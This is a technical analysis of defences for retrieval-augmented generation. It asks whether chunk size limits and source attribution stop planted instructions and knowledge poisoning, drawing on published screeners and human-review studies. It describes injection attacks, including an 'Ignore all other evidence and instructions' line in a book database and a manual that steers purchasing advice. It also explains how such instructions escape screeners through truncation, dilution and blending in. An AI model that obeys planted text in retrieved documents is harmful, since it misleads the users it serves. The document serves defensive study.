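# Chunk size limits and source attribution as defences in retrieval-augmented generation

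## How documents become chunks, and how a planted instruction reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches stored text relevant to a question and gives both to a language model, which writes an answer. Companies use RAG to answer questions from material that was not in the model's training data, such as internal manuals, support tickets, contracts and email. The stored text is usually divided into chunks, pieces of a document that the system stores, searches and retrieves as single units. Engineers commonly measure chunk length in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. An English token averages about four characters.

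Retrieval-augmented generation puts text from documents in front of the model, so anyone who can add text to one of those documents can put instructions there too. Two of the proposed defences work on the chunks. A chunk size limit enforces a maximum length for each chunk, and is meant to leave less text around a planted instruction to conceal it. Source attribution links every chunk to the document it came from, so that an operator who learns of a harmful answer can find and remove the document behind it.

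### From file to answer

A RAG system ingests documents in advance, turning them into searchable chunks, and then answers questions as users ask them. *Securing RAG* (2025), which sorts security risks by the part of the system they affect, treats ingestion as an offline process because it happens before any question is asked.

Ingestion starts with loading files from sources the operator chooses, such as a shared folder, a wiki, a mailbox or a web crawl. Text extraction then converts each PDF, office document or web page into plain text. This step discards the layout but often keeps text that no human reader would notice, such as white letters on a white background.

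A splitter cuts the plain text into chunks. Chroma, which makes a database for RAG systems, recommends recursive splitting in its documentation as a starting point for most text. This method cuts at paragraph breaks first. If a paragraph still exceeds the size limit, the splitter cuts it at line breaks, then between sentences, and as a last resort between words. Many systems add overlap by repeating the end of one chunk at the start of the next, so that an idea that spans the cut is more likely to stay whole in one chunk.

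An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The database stores the vector with the chunk's text and some metadata. The metadata can include a document identifier (a stable label shared by every chunk cut from the same document) and a provenance record, which says which document, version and route the chunk came from. Keeping such metadata is routine. A post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a RAG service that keeps a table of chunk metadata simply to work out which chunks to insert or update when the source files change.

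When a user asks a question, the embedding model also turns it into a vector, and the search step returns the k chunks that match it best, called the top-k. Some systems then run a reranker, a second model that re-scores the retrieved chunks against the question and keeps the best ones.

The next step, prompt assembly, is crude. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes an example in which the software writes a general instruction about being a helpful system, adds the user's question after the label "QUESTION" and then the retrieved sentence after the label "CITATIONS", and submits everything as a single prompt. The model writes its answer from that prompt, and the interface may show a citation (a reference to a source) beside the answer. A careful operator also keeps a retrieval log, outside the model, of the chunks that went into the prompt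 for each answer.

### Why systems cut documents up

Even a modest collection of documents is too large for a model to take in at once. Chroma adds that sending whole files is wasteful even when they fit, since a user who asks for a default timeout needs only one paragraph of a 20-page configuration guide.

Embedding models impose a tighter limit. Many accept between 512 and 8,192 tokens, and Chroma warns that the vector does not represent text past the limit. Suppose an operator stores 4,000-token chunks (about the most that Chroma's cap of 16KB per record allows) and uses an embedding model that stops at 512 tokens. A planted instruction at the 3,000th token then has no effect on the search, but the language model still receives it whenever the first 512 tokens match a user's question.

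Small pieces also make search more precise. The vector for one paragraph about timeouts lies close to the vector for a question about timeouts, whereas the vector for a whole chapter blends all the chapter's topics. Pieces that are too small are hard to understand without the surrounding text, so operators choose a size in between. The software company Red Hat leaves the choice to its customers, and its documentation page *RAG settings* suggests smaller chunks for precise retrieval and larger ones for tasks such as summarization.

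A maximum chunk length is already a standard setting, which operators usually choose to improve answers. If they also use it as a security control, the best length for security may differ from the best length for answer quality.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user types this input. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in content that the model will read, such as a document or an email, and the user who triggers it may be entirely innocent. NVIDIA calls the variety that concerns RAG "stored prompt injection". The text stays in the database and can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

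According to Red Hat, a planted instruction works because the developer's instructions and the material to process arrive as one stream of text, and current models have no architectural way to tell the two apart. The labels in NVIDIA's prompt are part of that same text. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, points out that developers make the problem worse by treating user input as untrusted and database results as trusted, although both end up in the same prompt.

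NVIDIA illustrates the attack with a small database of people's reading tastes, one line per person, which users fill in through a web form. An attacker puts a different sort of line into the free-text field. It opens with a question about what books people enjoy, continues with "Ignore all other evidence and instructions", and ends with the claim that everyone's favourite book is *The Divine Comedy*. A user then asks what Sonia Young enjoys. Her real entry names Sherlock Holmes, but the search returns the attacker's line along with hers, and the application answers with the attacker's book. The opening question in the planted line is probably no accident. It resembles what users ask, which pulls the line's vector towards their questions. (This is a constructed illustration, and NVIDIA reports no success rate for it.)

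Knowledge poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker plants false statements rather than instructions so that the model repeats them. NVIDIA's medical case is an example, because the inserted text invents side effects for a drug or recommends a dangerous dose but gives the model no orders. The line about *The Divine Comedy* combines both attacks. Without the order to ignore other evidence, it would still contain a false statement, which the model might repeat despite that evidence. False statements alone can be effective. Schneider cites research from the 2025 USENIX Security conference in which five documents crafted for one specific query, in a database of millions, manipulated the response more than 90% of the time.

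Short chunks defend only against planted instructions. Screening, the automatic checking of text for such instructions before the model reads it, cannot detect a false dosage that reads like the true ones, and shortening the chunks does not change that. Source attribution helps against both planted instructions and false information, because an operator who can trace a chunk to its document can remove either one just as easily.

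The attacker needs little control. The attacker assumed here can write text into one document that the system will ingest, choose the wording and position of that text, and guess roughly what users will ask, but cannot change the software, the developer's instructions, the chunk settings or anyone's question. Adding the text does not require a break-in. NVIDIA mentions web forms, as well as wikis and code repositories that a scraper may later collect, and asks operators to consider everyone who has ever had write access to a source. Once ingested, the text can reach any user whose question it matches. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* notes that a retriever returns the chunks with the highest similarity and has no built-in check on which user may see which document.

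These assumptions match real cases. Wiz, a security vendor, describes EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability through which an instruction in a single email reached the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), a security audit of a working open-source RAG chatbot, reports four issues whose possible results include poisoned answers and inaccurate ingestion of documents. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) builds a threat model for a generic RAG system and counts poisoning among the significant risks.

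### One manual, four lengths

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing staff use a RAG assistant whose documents include a 12,000-token supplier manual. The manual contains one planted instruction of 40 tokens, about 160 characters, for the model to recommend this supplier regardless of how it compares with others. The splitter cuts without overlap, and no cut falls inside the instruction. With chunks of 250, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens, the manual becomes 48, 12 or 3 chunks, and the instruction fills 16%, 4% or 1% of the chunk that contains it.

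Those percentages make it tempting to think of the chunk as the text that everybody and everything in the system looks at. In practice four texts are in play, and each has its own length:

- The text embedded is what the embedding model turns into a vector.
- The text screened is what a screening model judges in one pass, also known as its screening window.
- The text reviewed is what a person reads when deciding whether the material is safe.
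- The text given to the model is whatever prompt assembly puts into the prompt.

A chunk size limit directly limits how much text is embedded at once. It limits how much is screened, reviewed or added to the prompt at once only if an engineer has built those steps around the same chunk, and there are ordinary reasons not to. A screener that runs at upload, before the splitter, receives the whole manual. A screener that runs after the search may receive all the retrieved chunks joined together, so four chunks of 1,000 tokens become one input of 4,000. A human reviewer is more likely to open the manual than to read its 48 chunks separately.

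The amount of text given to the model also depends on k, the number of chunks retrieved. Chroma observes that operators whose chunks are too small to hold complete answers compensate by fetching 10 or 20 of them instead of 3 or 4. Twenty chunks of 250 tokens come to 5,000 tokens, while four chunks of 1,000 come to 4,000, so lowering the chunk size limit can lengthen the prompt.

The hard case is the parent passage, a longer stretch of the document that some systems give the model in place of the small chunk that matched. Designers do this because small chunks are easier to match and long passages are easier to answer from. Suppose the manufacturer's system searches 250-token chunks but gives the model 4,000-token parents. Each full parent covers 16 chunks, so the instruction that fills 16% of its own chunk fills only 1% of what the model reads, the same share as if the operator had never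 set the lower limit.

The planted chunk also no longer has to match the user's question. A question that matches any of its 15 clean neighbours fetches the same parent, which includes the instruction. The attacker who wrote that decoy question into NVIDIA's book database would not have needed it here, because the supplier's honest paragraphs about delivery times and spare parts already match users' questions.

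Both systems in this table have a chunk size limit of 250 tokens. The figures are illustrative, and the percentages show the instruction's share of each text.

| Text | Same chunk used throughout | Whole-file checks, parent passages |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 250 tokens (16%) | 250 tokens (16%) |
| Screened in one pass | 250 tokens (16%) | 12,000 tokens (0.3%) |
| Reviewed by a person | 250 tokens (16%) | 12,000 tokens (0.3%) |
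| Given to the model for one match | 250 tokens (16%) | 4,000 tokens (1%) |

The limit protects fully only when the four lengths are equal. When they differ, it can still protect partially, depending on when screening runs. If the system screens every 250-token chunk during ingestion, the screener has examined all of each parent passage in short pieces, so the limit still helps it even though the limit no longer bounds what the model reads. If the system screens only the matched chunk, after the search, the other 3,750 tokens of the parent reach the model unchecked. A reported chunk size of 250 tokens is therefore not enough to tell which of these systems an operator runs.

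### What the published guidance recommends

In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the best-known list of risks in this area. Prompt injection ranks first. SC Media lists vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry closest to RAG, ninth. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, a vote of practitioners carried 75% of the weight in the ranking, and data from 6,639 real incidents carried the other 25%.

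Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list based on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight it so hard that few clean successes reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare for some other reason.

The 2026 edition's general advice is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it happens. This advice supports source attribution, which helps an operator clean up after a successful attack, more than a chunk size limit, which is meant to prevent one. OWASP's earlier entry on RAG, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, supports attribution in more detail. It recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, tagging and classifying the contents of the knowledge base,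 and keeping detailed immutable logs of retrieval. The tags are mainly for access control, but they can also help an operator work out where a chunk came from. OWASP also has a cheat sheet titled "RAG Security", listed in OWASP Hub's *Cheat Sheet Hub*, a third-party index.

In its post, NVIDIA suggests limiting the length of entries in the book database, parsing them and transforming them into other formats. A length limit is a strong control there because the longest legitimate entry in the example has 12 words and the attacker's has 24, so a cap of 15 words blocks the attack as written. For less structured material, NVIDIA discusses data sources and write access but does not mention length.

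The reason for capping entries does not apply to chunks. A cap on entries limits how much an attacker can write, but a chunk size limit still admits all 12,000 tokens of the supplier manual and only determines where they are split. A 40-token instruction fits whole into even the 250-token chunk. If short chunks help, it must be because a screener or reviewer finds the instruction more easily in them.

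### The argument for short chunks

Spelled out, that reasoning needs three premises:

1. Screening is weaker on long text. A screening model misses a planted instruction of a given length more often as the text around it in the screening window grows.
2. Human review is weaker on long text. A person who checks a long passage overlooks the same instruction more often than a person who checks a short one.
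3. The buried instruction still works on the model. As the surrounding text grows, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the system does or says what the attacker wanted) falls less than the checkers' chance of catching the instruction.

A lower chunk size limit lets through fewer planted instructions that work, provided that chunk length determines what the screener or reviewer looks at.

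The argument works with either screening or review alone, so a defender who employs no reviewers can drop premise 2. Every defender needs premise 3, because if added text distracted the model as badly as it distracts the checkers, a long chunk would hide the instruction from them but also stop it from working on the model. Cutting the manual into 48 pieces could then even make the attack stronger.

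## How chunk length affects automatic screening

Premise 1 is that a screening model misses a planted instruction more often when more text surrounds the instruction. Most screening models are classifiers, which take in a passage and return a label or a score instead of writing text. If the score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software drops the passage, holds it back or alerts someone.

A separate screening step is useful even when the answering model is good. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models web pages that contained planted instructions. Each model handled every page twice, once while carrying out a user's task and once only to decide whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of cases where a model followed the planted instruction, the same model recognised the attack when asked to look for it.

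Long text can weaken automatic screening through truncation, dilution or distraction. With truncation, the screener doesn't process text beyond its input window. With dilution, one score covers a long passage, so a short instruction surrounded by harmless text has little effect on the score. Distraction occurs when the harmless text resembles instructions. These problems are easy to confuse in test results, but they have different remedies.

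### Truncation and the limits of current tools

The input limits of current screening tools differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that anyone can download, is at the low end. The classifiers label text "benign" or "malicious". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives their input limit as 512 tokens and recommends splitting longer text into segments to scan in parallel. An engineer has to build the splitting step. Without it, a model that stops at its limit would scan only the first 4% of the 12,000-token supplier manual, about an eighth of a 4,000-token chunk, or about half of a 1,000-token chunk.

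Model Armor, a screening service from Google Cloud, is at the high end. It checks up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, enough for five such manuals at once. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the limit was 2,000 tokens in May 2025 and 10,000 that July, and it reached its present level on 25 August 2026. Advice to keep chunks under 2,000 tokens to suit this tool is therefore out of date.

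Google has also changed what happens to longer text. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that text over the limit reduced detection accuracy without producing an error. The service now returns MATCH_FOUND if it detects an attack in over-long text and EXECUTION_SKIPPED if it does not. An application that blocks only on a match would still pass the skipped text to the language model, so its developers need to treat a skipped result as unscreened text.

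Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* states that its Prompt Shields tool accepts a user prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents per request, with a combined total of 10,000 characters for the documents. An earlier preview page, *Prompt Shields*, states that longer input produces an error. The limit appears unchanged, since TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, a guide to using the service through TrueFoundry's software, still gave it in August 2026. Ten thousand characters is about 2,500 English tokens, so a single request can hold one 1,000-token chunk but not four retrieved for the same question.

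Amazon's limits are less clear. AWS's *Quotas* lists 1,500 requests per minute and no maximum text length for the newer of two ways to call Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) likewise describes limits on traffic per second for the service in general. A developer, giulio-leone, reports in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429* that the older call fails with a "too many requests" error when one request exceeds 25,000 characters. That figure comes from a proposed change to someone else's software, so an operator should test it before relying on it. The record in AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives both the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total, so an operator can check whether any text went unscreened.

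For the supplier manual, at four characters per token, the limits work out as follows.

| Tool and limit per request | 250-token chunk | 1,000-token chunk | 4,000-token chunk | Whole manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (512 tokens) | Fits | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Prompt Shields (10,000 characters) | Fits | Fits | Too long | Too long |
| Bedrock Guardrails, older call (25,000 characters, as reported by a developer) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Too long |
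| Model Armor (65,536 tokens) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Truncation is therefore a reason to keep chunks short when screening with Prompt Guard, but not with Model Armor. It is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because an engineer can check the text's length against the documented limit before sending it.

### Dilution

A passage that fits the window can still be too long to judge with a single result. Amazon's newer call, for example, returns a prompt injection score between 0 and 1, according to Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks API*.

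A crude screener might give every token a suspicion score and report the average for the chunk. If tokens in the planted instruction score 1 and ordinary tokens score 0.05, the 40-token instruction produces an average of about 0.20 in a 250-token chunk, 0.09 in a 1,000-token chunk and 0.06 in a 4,000-token chunk. A threshold of 0.15 would catch the instruction only in the shortest chunk. A threshold of 0.055 would catch it in all three but leave almost no margin above clean text, which averages 0.05.

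Real screeners are less crude than this because their neural networks can give a few words most of the weight, though how well they do so depends on training. Dilution therefore has to be measured in each screener and can't be inferred from the percentages alone.

A designer can avoid dilution by scoring many short stretches of the text and reporting the highest score. Adding harmless text cannot lower that score, but it makes false alarms more likely, because each added stretch is another chance for something harmless to score above the threshold.

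### Distraction

Dilution would occur even if the surrounding text were a list of part numbers, whereas distraction depends on the content of that text. A supplier manual, for example, contains many instructions, such as to disconnect the power before opening the housing or to quote the customer number on every return. A screener has to distinguish these from an instruction aimed at the language model.

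*BrowseSafe* (2025) tests defences for AI systems that browse the web by embedding attacks in realistic pages with about as much distracting text as such systems normally encounter. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that three harmless texts resembling prompts were enough to lower detection accuracy. Attacks hidden in a page's code comments, which visitors never see, were easier to detect than attacks in visible areas such as the footer.

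Those results concern the number of distractors and the position of the attack, so they bear on chunk length only indirectly. A 4,000-token chunk of the manual will usually surround the planted instruction with more harmless instructions than a 250-token chunk will. Splitting the manual into smaller chunks moves most of those harmless instructions into other chunks, where each can still set off a false alarm.

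False alarms of this kind are common even with strong models. BrowseSafe++, the successor to BrowseSafe, pairs each attacked page with a copy of the same page without the attack, so a screener cannot score well by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean copies, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but it missed more attacks. Its accuracy figures imply that it missed about a fifth of those on pages in HTML, the code in which web pages are written, against about 3% for Astra. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs did better than either model on HTML, with a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, but that rate rose to 7.4% on the same pages in Markdown, a plainer format without most of the layout code.

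The comparison of formats is a rough natural experiment on dilution. Markdown usually surrounds the same planted instruction with less text, so detection should improve if dilution is the main problem. It improved slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 but got slightly worse for GPT-5.5. The share detected was 14 to 16 points lower in Markdown for some kinds of attack, including claims about the user's preferences, but only about 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. This is weak evidence about length, because layout code may contain clues that help a screener. The result still matters for RAG, because text extraction strips out layout in much the same way.

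### Experiments on long documents

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing detectors on clean and attacked texts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The attacked texts were 100 samples from each of six datasets, which included research papers, government reports, news and computer code, with an instruction inserted at a random position in each sample.

Meta's Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed 50% to 99% of the attacks, and on five of the six datasets it missed at least 84%. The other two detectors, DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, flagged every text, with or without an attack. Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the instruction taking up only a small share of a long text.

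Truncation could explain most of the Prompt Guard result, so the result may support premise 1 less strongly than it appears to. If the classifier received each text whole and read only the first 512 tokens, it would have read 13% of the shortest texts and 3% of the longest. Because the instruction was at a random position, roughly 87% to 97% of the attacks would have been in the unread part, which is close to the share it missed on most of the datasets. In that case, the remedy is to split the texts, as Meta recommends, and the result is little evidence of how well the classifier handles a long passage that it reads in full.

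DataSentinel and AttentionTracker fit the premise even less well, because they missed no attacks. But a detector that flags everything is useless, and an operator who raised its threshold to stop the false alarms might well start to miss attacks.

The results for PromptArmor are better evidence of dilution or distraction. This defence asks a general-purpose language model to find planted instructions and delete them. Geng and colleagues wrote their own version with GPT-4o, whose window was large enough for texts of this length, so truncation is an unlikely cause of its failures. It cut the attack success rate from 97% to 44% on government reports, but only from 92% to 74% on research papers and from 73% to 66% on computer code. The comparison lacks short versions of the same texts, so some of these failures might have occurred at any length.

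PISanitizer, the team's own defence, is a counterexample to the premise. It prompts a small language model to obey any instruction in the text, then measures which words the model gives the most weight as it produces the first token of its reply. If one cluster of words stands out enough, PISanitizer deletes it and repeats the check, up to five times. An instruction that strongly affects the model tends to stand out for that reason, however much text surrounds it.

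With this defence in place, the attack success rate was at most 4% on the long texts and at most 2% on a separate set of short ones. The check took about 1.8 seconds on texts of several thousand tokens. The designers tested their own tool, and the long and short sets differed in more than length, but the results show that screening can work well on long text even though some screeners perform poorly on it.

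On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks using software tools, PISanitizer lowered performance on attack-free tasks from 82% to 71%. Of the 13 affected cases, 11 contained a legitimate instruction that the task needed, such as a request to pay an amount into a named bank account. Whether such a request is genuine depends on who owns the account, which the screener could not determine from the surrounding text, however long it was.

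None of these experiments varies the chunk size of a RAG system. A direct test would cut the same manual into chunks of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, plant the same instruction and run the same screener on every chunk. It would also have to set the screener's threshold separately for each length, so that all three versions produced the same number of false alarms per manual. Otherwise, the screener could appear to catch more attacks with short chunks only because it had more opportunities to raise an alarm.

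### The false-alarm bill

If the screener wrongly flags each clean chunk with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean manual of *n* chunks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for *p* = 0.5%, which would be a good rate, and for *p* = 4%, which is near the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 on whole web pages.

| Chunk length | Chunks in the manual | At least one false alarm, at 0.5% per chunk | At least one false alarm, at 4% per chunk |
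|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 48 | 21% | 86% |
| 1,000 tokens | 12 | 6% | 39% |
| 4,000 tokens | 3 | 1.5% | 12% |

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with a flagged chunk. If one flagged chunk is enough to reject a whole document, then at the 0.5% false-alarm rate an operator ingesting 1,000 clean manuals would reject about 214 with the shortest chunks and about 15 with the longest. If the system withholds only the flagged chunks, it loses about 60,000 tokens of clean text at either setting, because the shortest produces about 240 false alarms of 250 tokens each and the longest about 15 of 4,000 tokens each. Short chunks are therefore better suited to a system that can quarantine a single chunk than to one that accepts or rejects whole documents.

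The operator could instead raise the screener's threshold for flagging a chunk as an attack. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1.5% for a manual split into 48 chunks, the false-alarm rate per chunk would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.03%. The higher threshold would also miss more real attacks, so short chunks would improve security only if they made malicious instructions so much easier to detect that the screener still caught more attacks overall.

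Each assumption behind the table is open to doubt. The 0.5% rate is lower than any Chen and colleagues measured, although they measured web pages, not chunks. Most of their pages came from a collection that a working classifier or keyword rules had marked as suspicious, so the clean copies may be harder to judge than an ordinary manual.

False alarms on chunks from the same manual are unlikely to be independent, because the chunks share an author and a style. A screener that mistakes one maintenance order for an attack will probably mistake others in that manual, so false alarms would be concentrated in a few manuals. In the extreme case, where the screener treats all chunks of a manual alike, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per chunk gives each manual a 0.5% chance of an alarm at every chunk length.

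The most important assumption is that the false-alarm rate is the same at every chunk length. If false alarms come from particular harmless sentences scattered evenly through the manual, a 4,000-token chunk contains sixteen times as many of them as a 250-token chunk. Its false-alarm rate would then be 7.7% instead of 0.5%, and the chance of a false alarm per manual would be 21% at either length. But a very short chunk can cause a false alarm by losing the heading that explains a sentence. "Delete all existing records" is less alarming under the title "Resetting the device". An operator can find out which way the assumption is wrong by running the screener over a few hundred clean documents at each length.

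### Short windows over long chunks

The main objection to premise 1 as an argument for a chunk size limit is that a screener can check text in pieces shorter than the stored chunks. Software can slide a short window along a long chunk, or along the whole manual before the splitter runs, and screen each window separately. Windows of 250 tokens that overlap by 40 cover the supplier manual in 57 steps, and any instruction of up to 40 tokens appears whole in at least one window. This works equally well if the database stores 4,000-token chunks.

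Commercial software already limits the length of text sent for screening without changing the size of the stored chunks. AISIX, a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models, uses Microsoft's screening service. According to the AISIX documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the gateway sends at most 10,000 characters per call, splits anything longer and checks every piece. By default, it blocks the request if the service fails or takes too long.

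The objection succeeds against premise 1 as a reason for short chunks, because an operator can get any screening benefit of short text without a chunk size limit. The limit still protects against an engineer's oversight. In a system that sends each stored chunk straight to Prompt Guard, a limit of 250 tokens keeps the text inside the 512-token window even if nobody remembered to split it before screening. The margin also helps because the splitter and the screener may count tokens differently.

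Chunk length has little effect on the cost of screening unless the chunks are very short. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* explains that Microsoft charges for each 1,000 characters, rounded up per request. The manual has 48,000 characters, so without overlap it costs 48 units whether it is split into 250-token or 1,000-token pieces. The 57 overlapping windows cost 57 units. At the $0.38 per 1,000 units in LiteLLM's sample configuration, either bill is about two cents. Amazon also charges in units of about 1,000 characters, and HKU SPACE's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs*, a copy of an AWS post, notes that a batch of 600 characters costs as much as a full unit. Windows of that size would raise the manual's bill from 48 units to 80.

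Limits on the number of requests are more likely to cause trouble, particularly if screening runs after the search. A system that retrieves twenty chunks per question and screens each in its own call would reach Amazon's default limit of 1,500 requests a minute at 75 questions a minute, and Google's limit of 1,200 at 60. Screening during ingestion avoids this because each document then needs checking only once. However, the operator has to screen the documents again to benefit from a better screener, and Google alone introduced two new versions of its filter between May and September 2026.

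PromptLocate divides text into segments and uses DataSentinel to identify which ones contain the planted instruction. In tests by Geng and colleagues, it held attack success to between 0% and 7%, but producing an answer took over ten minutes on average, compared with about ten seconds without a defence. They attribute the delay to the number of segments it had to classify. PromptLocate also deleted so much clean text that the score on one retrieval task fell from 100% to 27% when there was no attack. Small classifiers avoid the delay, and the detector that Chen and colleagues trained costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run.

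Screening in short windows can miss instructions that are recognisable only together with text outside the window, and more computing power does not fix this. For example, one passage may define a term and a later passage may give an order that uses it, and each can look harmless alone. A second pass with a longer window may help, but it brings back dilution and distraction. A chunk size limit does not solve the problem, because it also shortens the pieces being screened, and the search may still place both passages in one prompt.

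Other instructions are hard to recognise at any length. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the classifier labels text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a category for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, because it found that goal too broad to be useful. The attacker's line in NVIDIA's book database fits the current definition because it includes an order to ignore all other evidence and instructions. The supplier manual's order to recommend one supplier may not fit, because it can do harm without mentioning any earlier instruction. To recognise it as an attack, a screener would have to know that the purchasing staff want an impartial comparison, and the manual does not contain that information.

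## How chunk length affects human review

Premise 2 is that people overlook a planted instruction more often in a long passage than in a short one. This matters only when somebody reads the text, and a large collection has too many chunks for anyone to read them all. A person might read the text when approving a document before the system indexes it, checking a chunk that a screener has flagged, or investigating a user's complaint about an answer.

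An approver wants to know whether the manual is accurate and up to date, and probably isn't thinking about attacks. Someone who checks a flagged chunk already has a reason to suspect an attack. An investigator knows the harmful answer and can search for wording that would produce it, so chunk length probably matters least in that case.

### Reviewers who are not expecting an attack

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing document approval. They had 15 people at a European university review README files, the introductory documents that accompany software projects. Each person received three files containing planted instructions that would make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) leak private data. The researchers asked them to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, but did not mention security.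 In 45 reviews, nobody identified a planted instruction as suspicious.

The reviewers may have noticed some of the instructions, though. In 24 reviews, the reviewer noted nothing abnormal, while 18 criticised only grammar or awkward phrasing and 3 expressed a vague unease without identifying the instruction. If the 18 were criticising the planted sentence, those reviewers saw it but mistook it for poor writing, and a shorter passage would not have helped them. Some of the sample comments, such as a complaint about a long "About" paragraph, may refer to other text. *SusBench* (2025) reports a similar mistake on websites to which researchers had added manipulative pop-ups and offers. Of 29 participants, 25 believed that these came from the sites themselves.

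None of the 15 participants in the README experiment spotted the instructions, but the sample was too small to rule out that some such readers could. Even if 18% of them could, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The participants also had no reason to look for an attack. Kao and colleagues separately asked GPT-4o whether README files were safe, and it flagged 90% of those with an instruction in the text and none of the clean ones. People might also have done much better if asked that question, but the experiment did not test this.

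Warnings seem to help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates, much as the supplier manual is meant to change purchasing advice. The researchers then asked whether anything in the output had seemed unusual. Among participants given a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 25% of those interrupted by an alert at the suspicious output. Technical expertise did not help. With the disclaimer alone, 6.8% of the technical experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the other participants.

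The alerts helped most where the output was easy to check. The share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel-booking task. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of checking details such as itineraries. This gives premise 2 some indirect support, since a 250-token chunk takes less effort to check than a 4,000-token one. One participant admitted to checking only the first few results and trusting the rest, and someone who reviewed chunks this way would leave more of a long one unread. But the tasks differed in many ways besides effort, and participants were judging an agent's output, not retrieved text. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so its percentages are best treated as approximate.

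### Short items and missing context

Reviewers have done well with short items. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 60 harmful instructions in an AI agent's memory, a file of short notes that the agent consults in later tasks. Automatic filters stopped 47 of them, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13 during a routine check.

Length is only one possible reason these reviewers succeeded where the README reviewers failed. They were checking the entries for errors, and some of the planted entries were blatant. One was an instruction to the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. That instruction is alarming on its own, whereas Kao and colleagues had written their README instructions to look like ordinary set-up steps.

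A less blatant instruction may be recognisable only because it clashes with the text around it. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), a paper on hidden triggers in language models, reports a test of this in which 34 students had to pick the one sample in five that contained a trigger, judging only by how natural the text seemed. In one set of samples, where the planted sentence differed from its surroundings in subject and style, 97% chose correctly. After the researchers rewrote the sentence to fit in, 44% did, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

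Short chunks can make an injected instruction harder for reviewers to spot by removing the surrounding text that makes it stand out. In the middle of a 1,000-token passage on torque settings, an instruction about comparing suppliers is plainly out of place. If the splitter puts the same instruction in a 250-token chunk between the end of one section and the start of another, the change of subject looks normal.

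### Evidence from code review and terms of service

Code reviewers also look for a small fault in a large amount of acceptable text. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change covering five files of similar length. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. When a faulty discount rule was in the first file, 34 out of 56 people noticed it, but only 18 out of 50 did when it was in the last. Position made no significant difference to whether people noticed the other defect, a missing line in a shipping calculation. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most still thought that position had not affected them.

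This experiment varied the order of the text, not its length. It suggests that a reviewer is more likely to miss an instruction near the end of the manual, and splitting the manual into 48 chunks doesn't change that if the reviewer still reads them in order. Software could shuffle the chunks so that an attacker can't count on the reviewer being tired when they reach the instruction, but then each chunk would lose its context.

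In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found a weaker version of the effect in 330,343 real code changes. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The odds that any given file received a comment also fell by about 8.7% with each extra file in the change.

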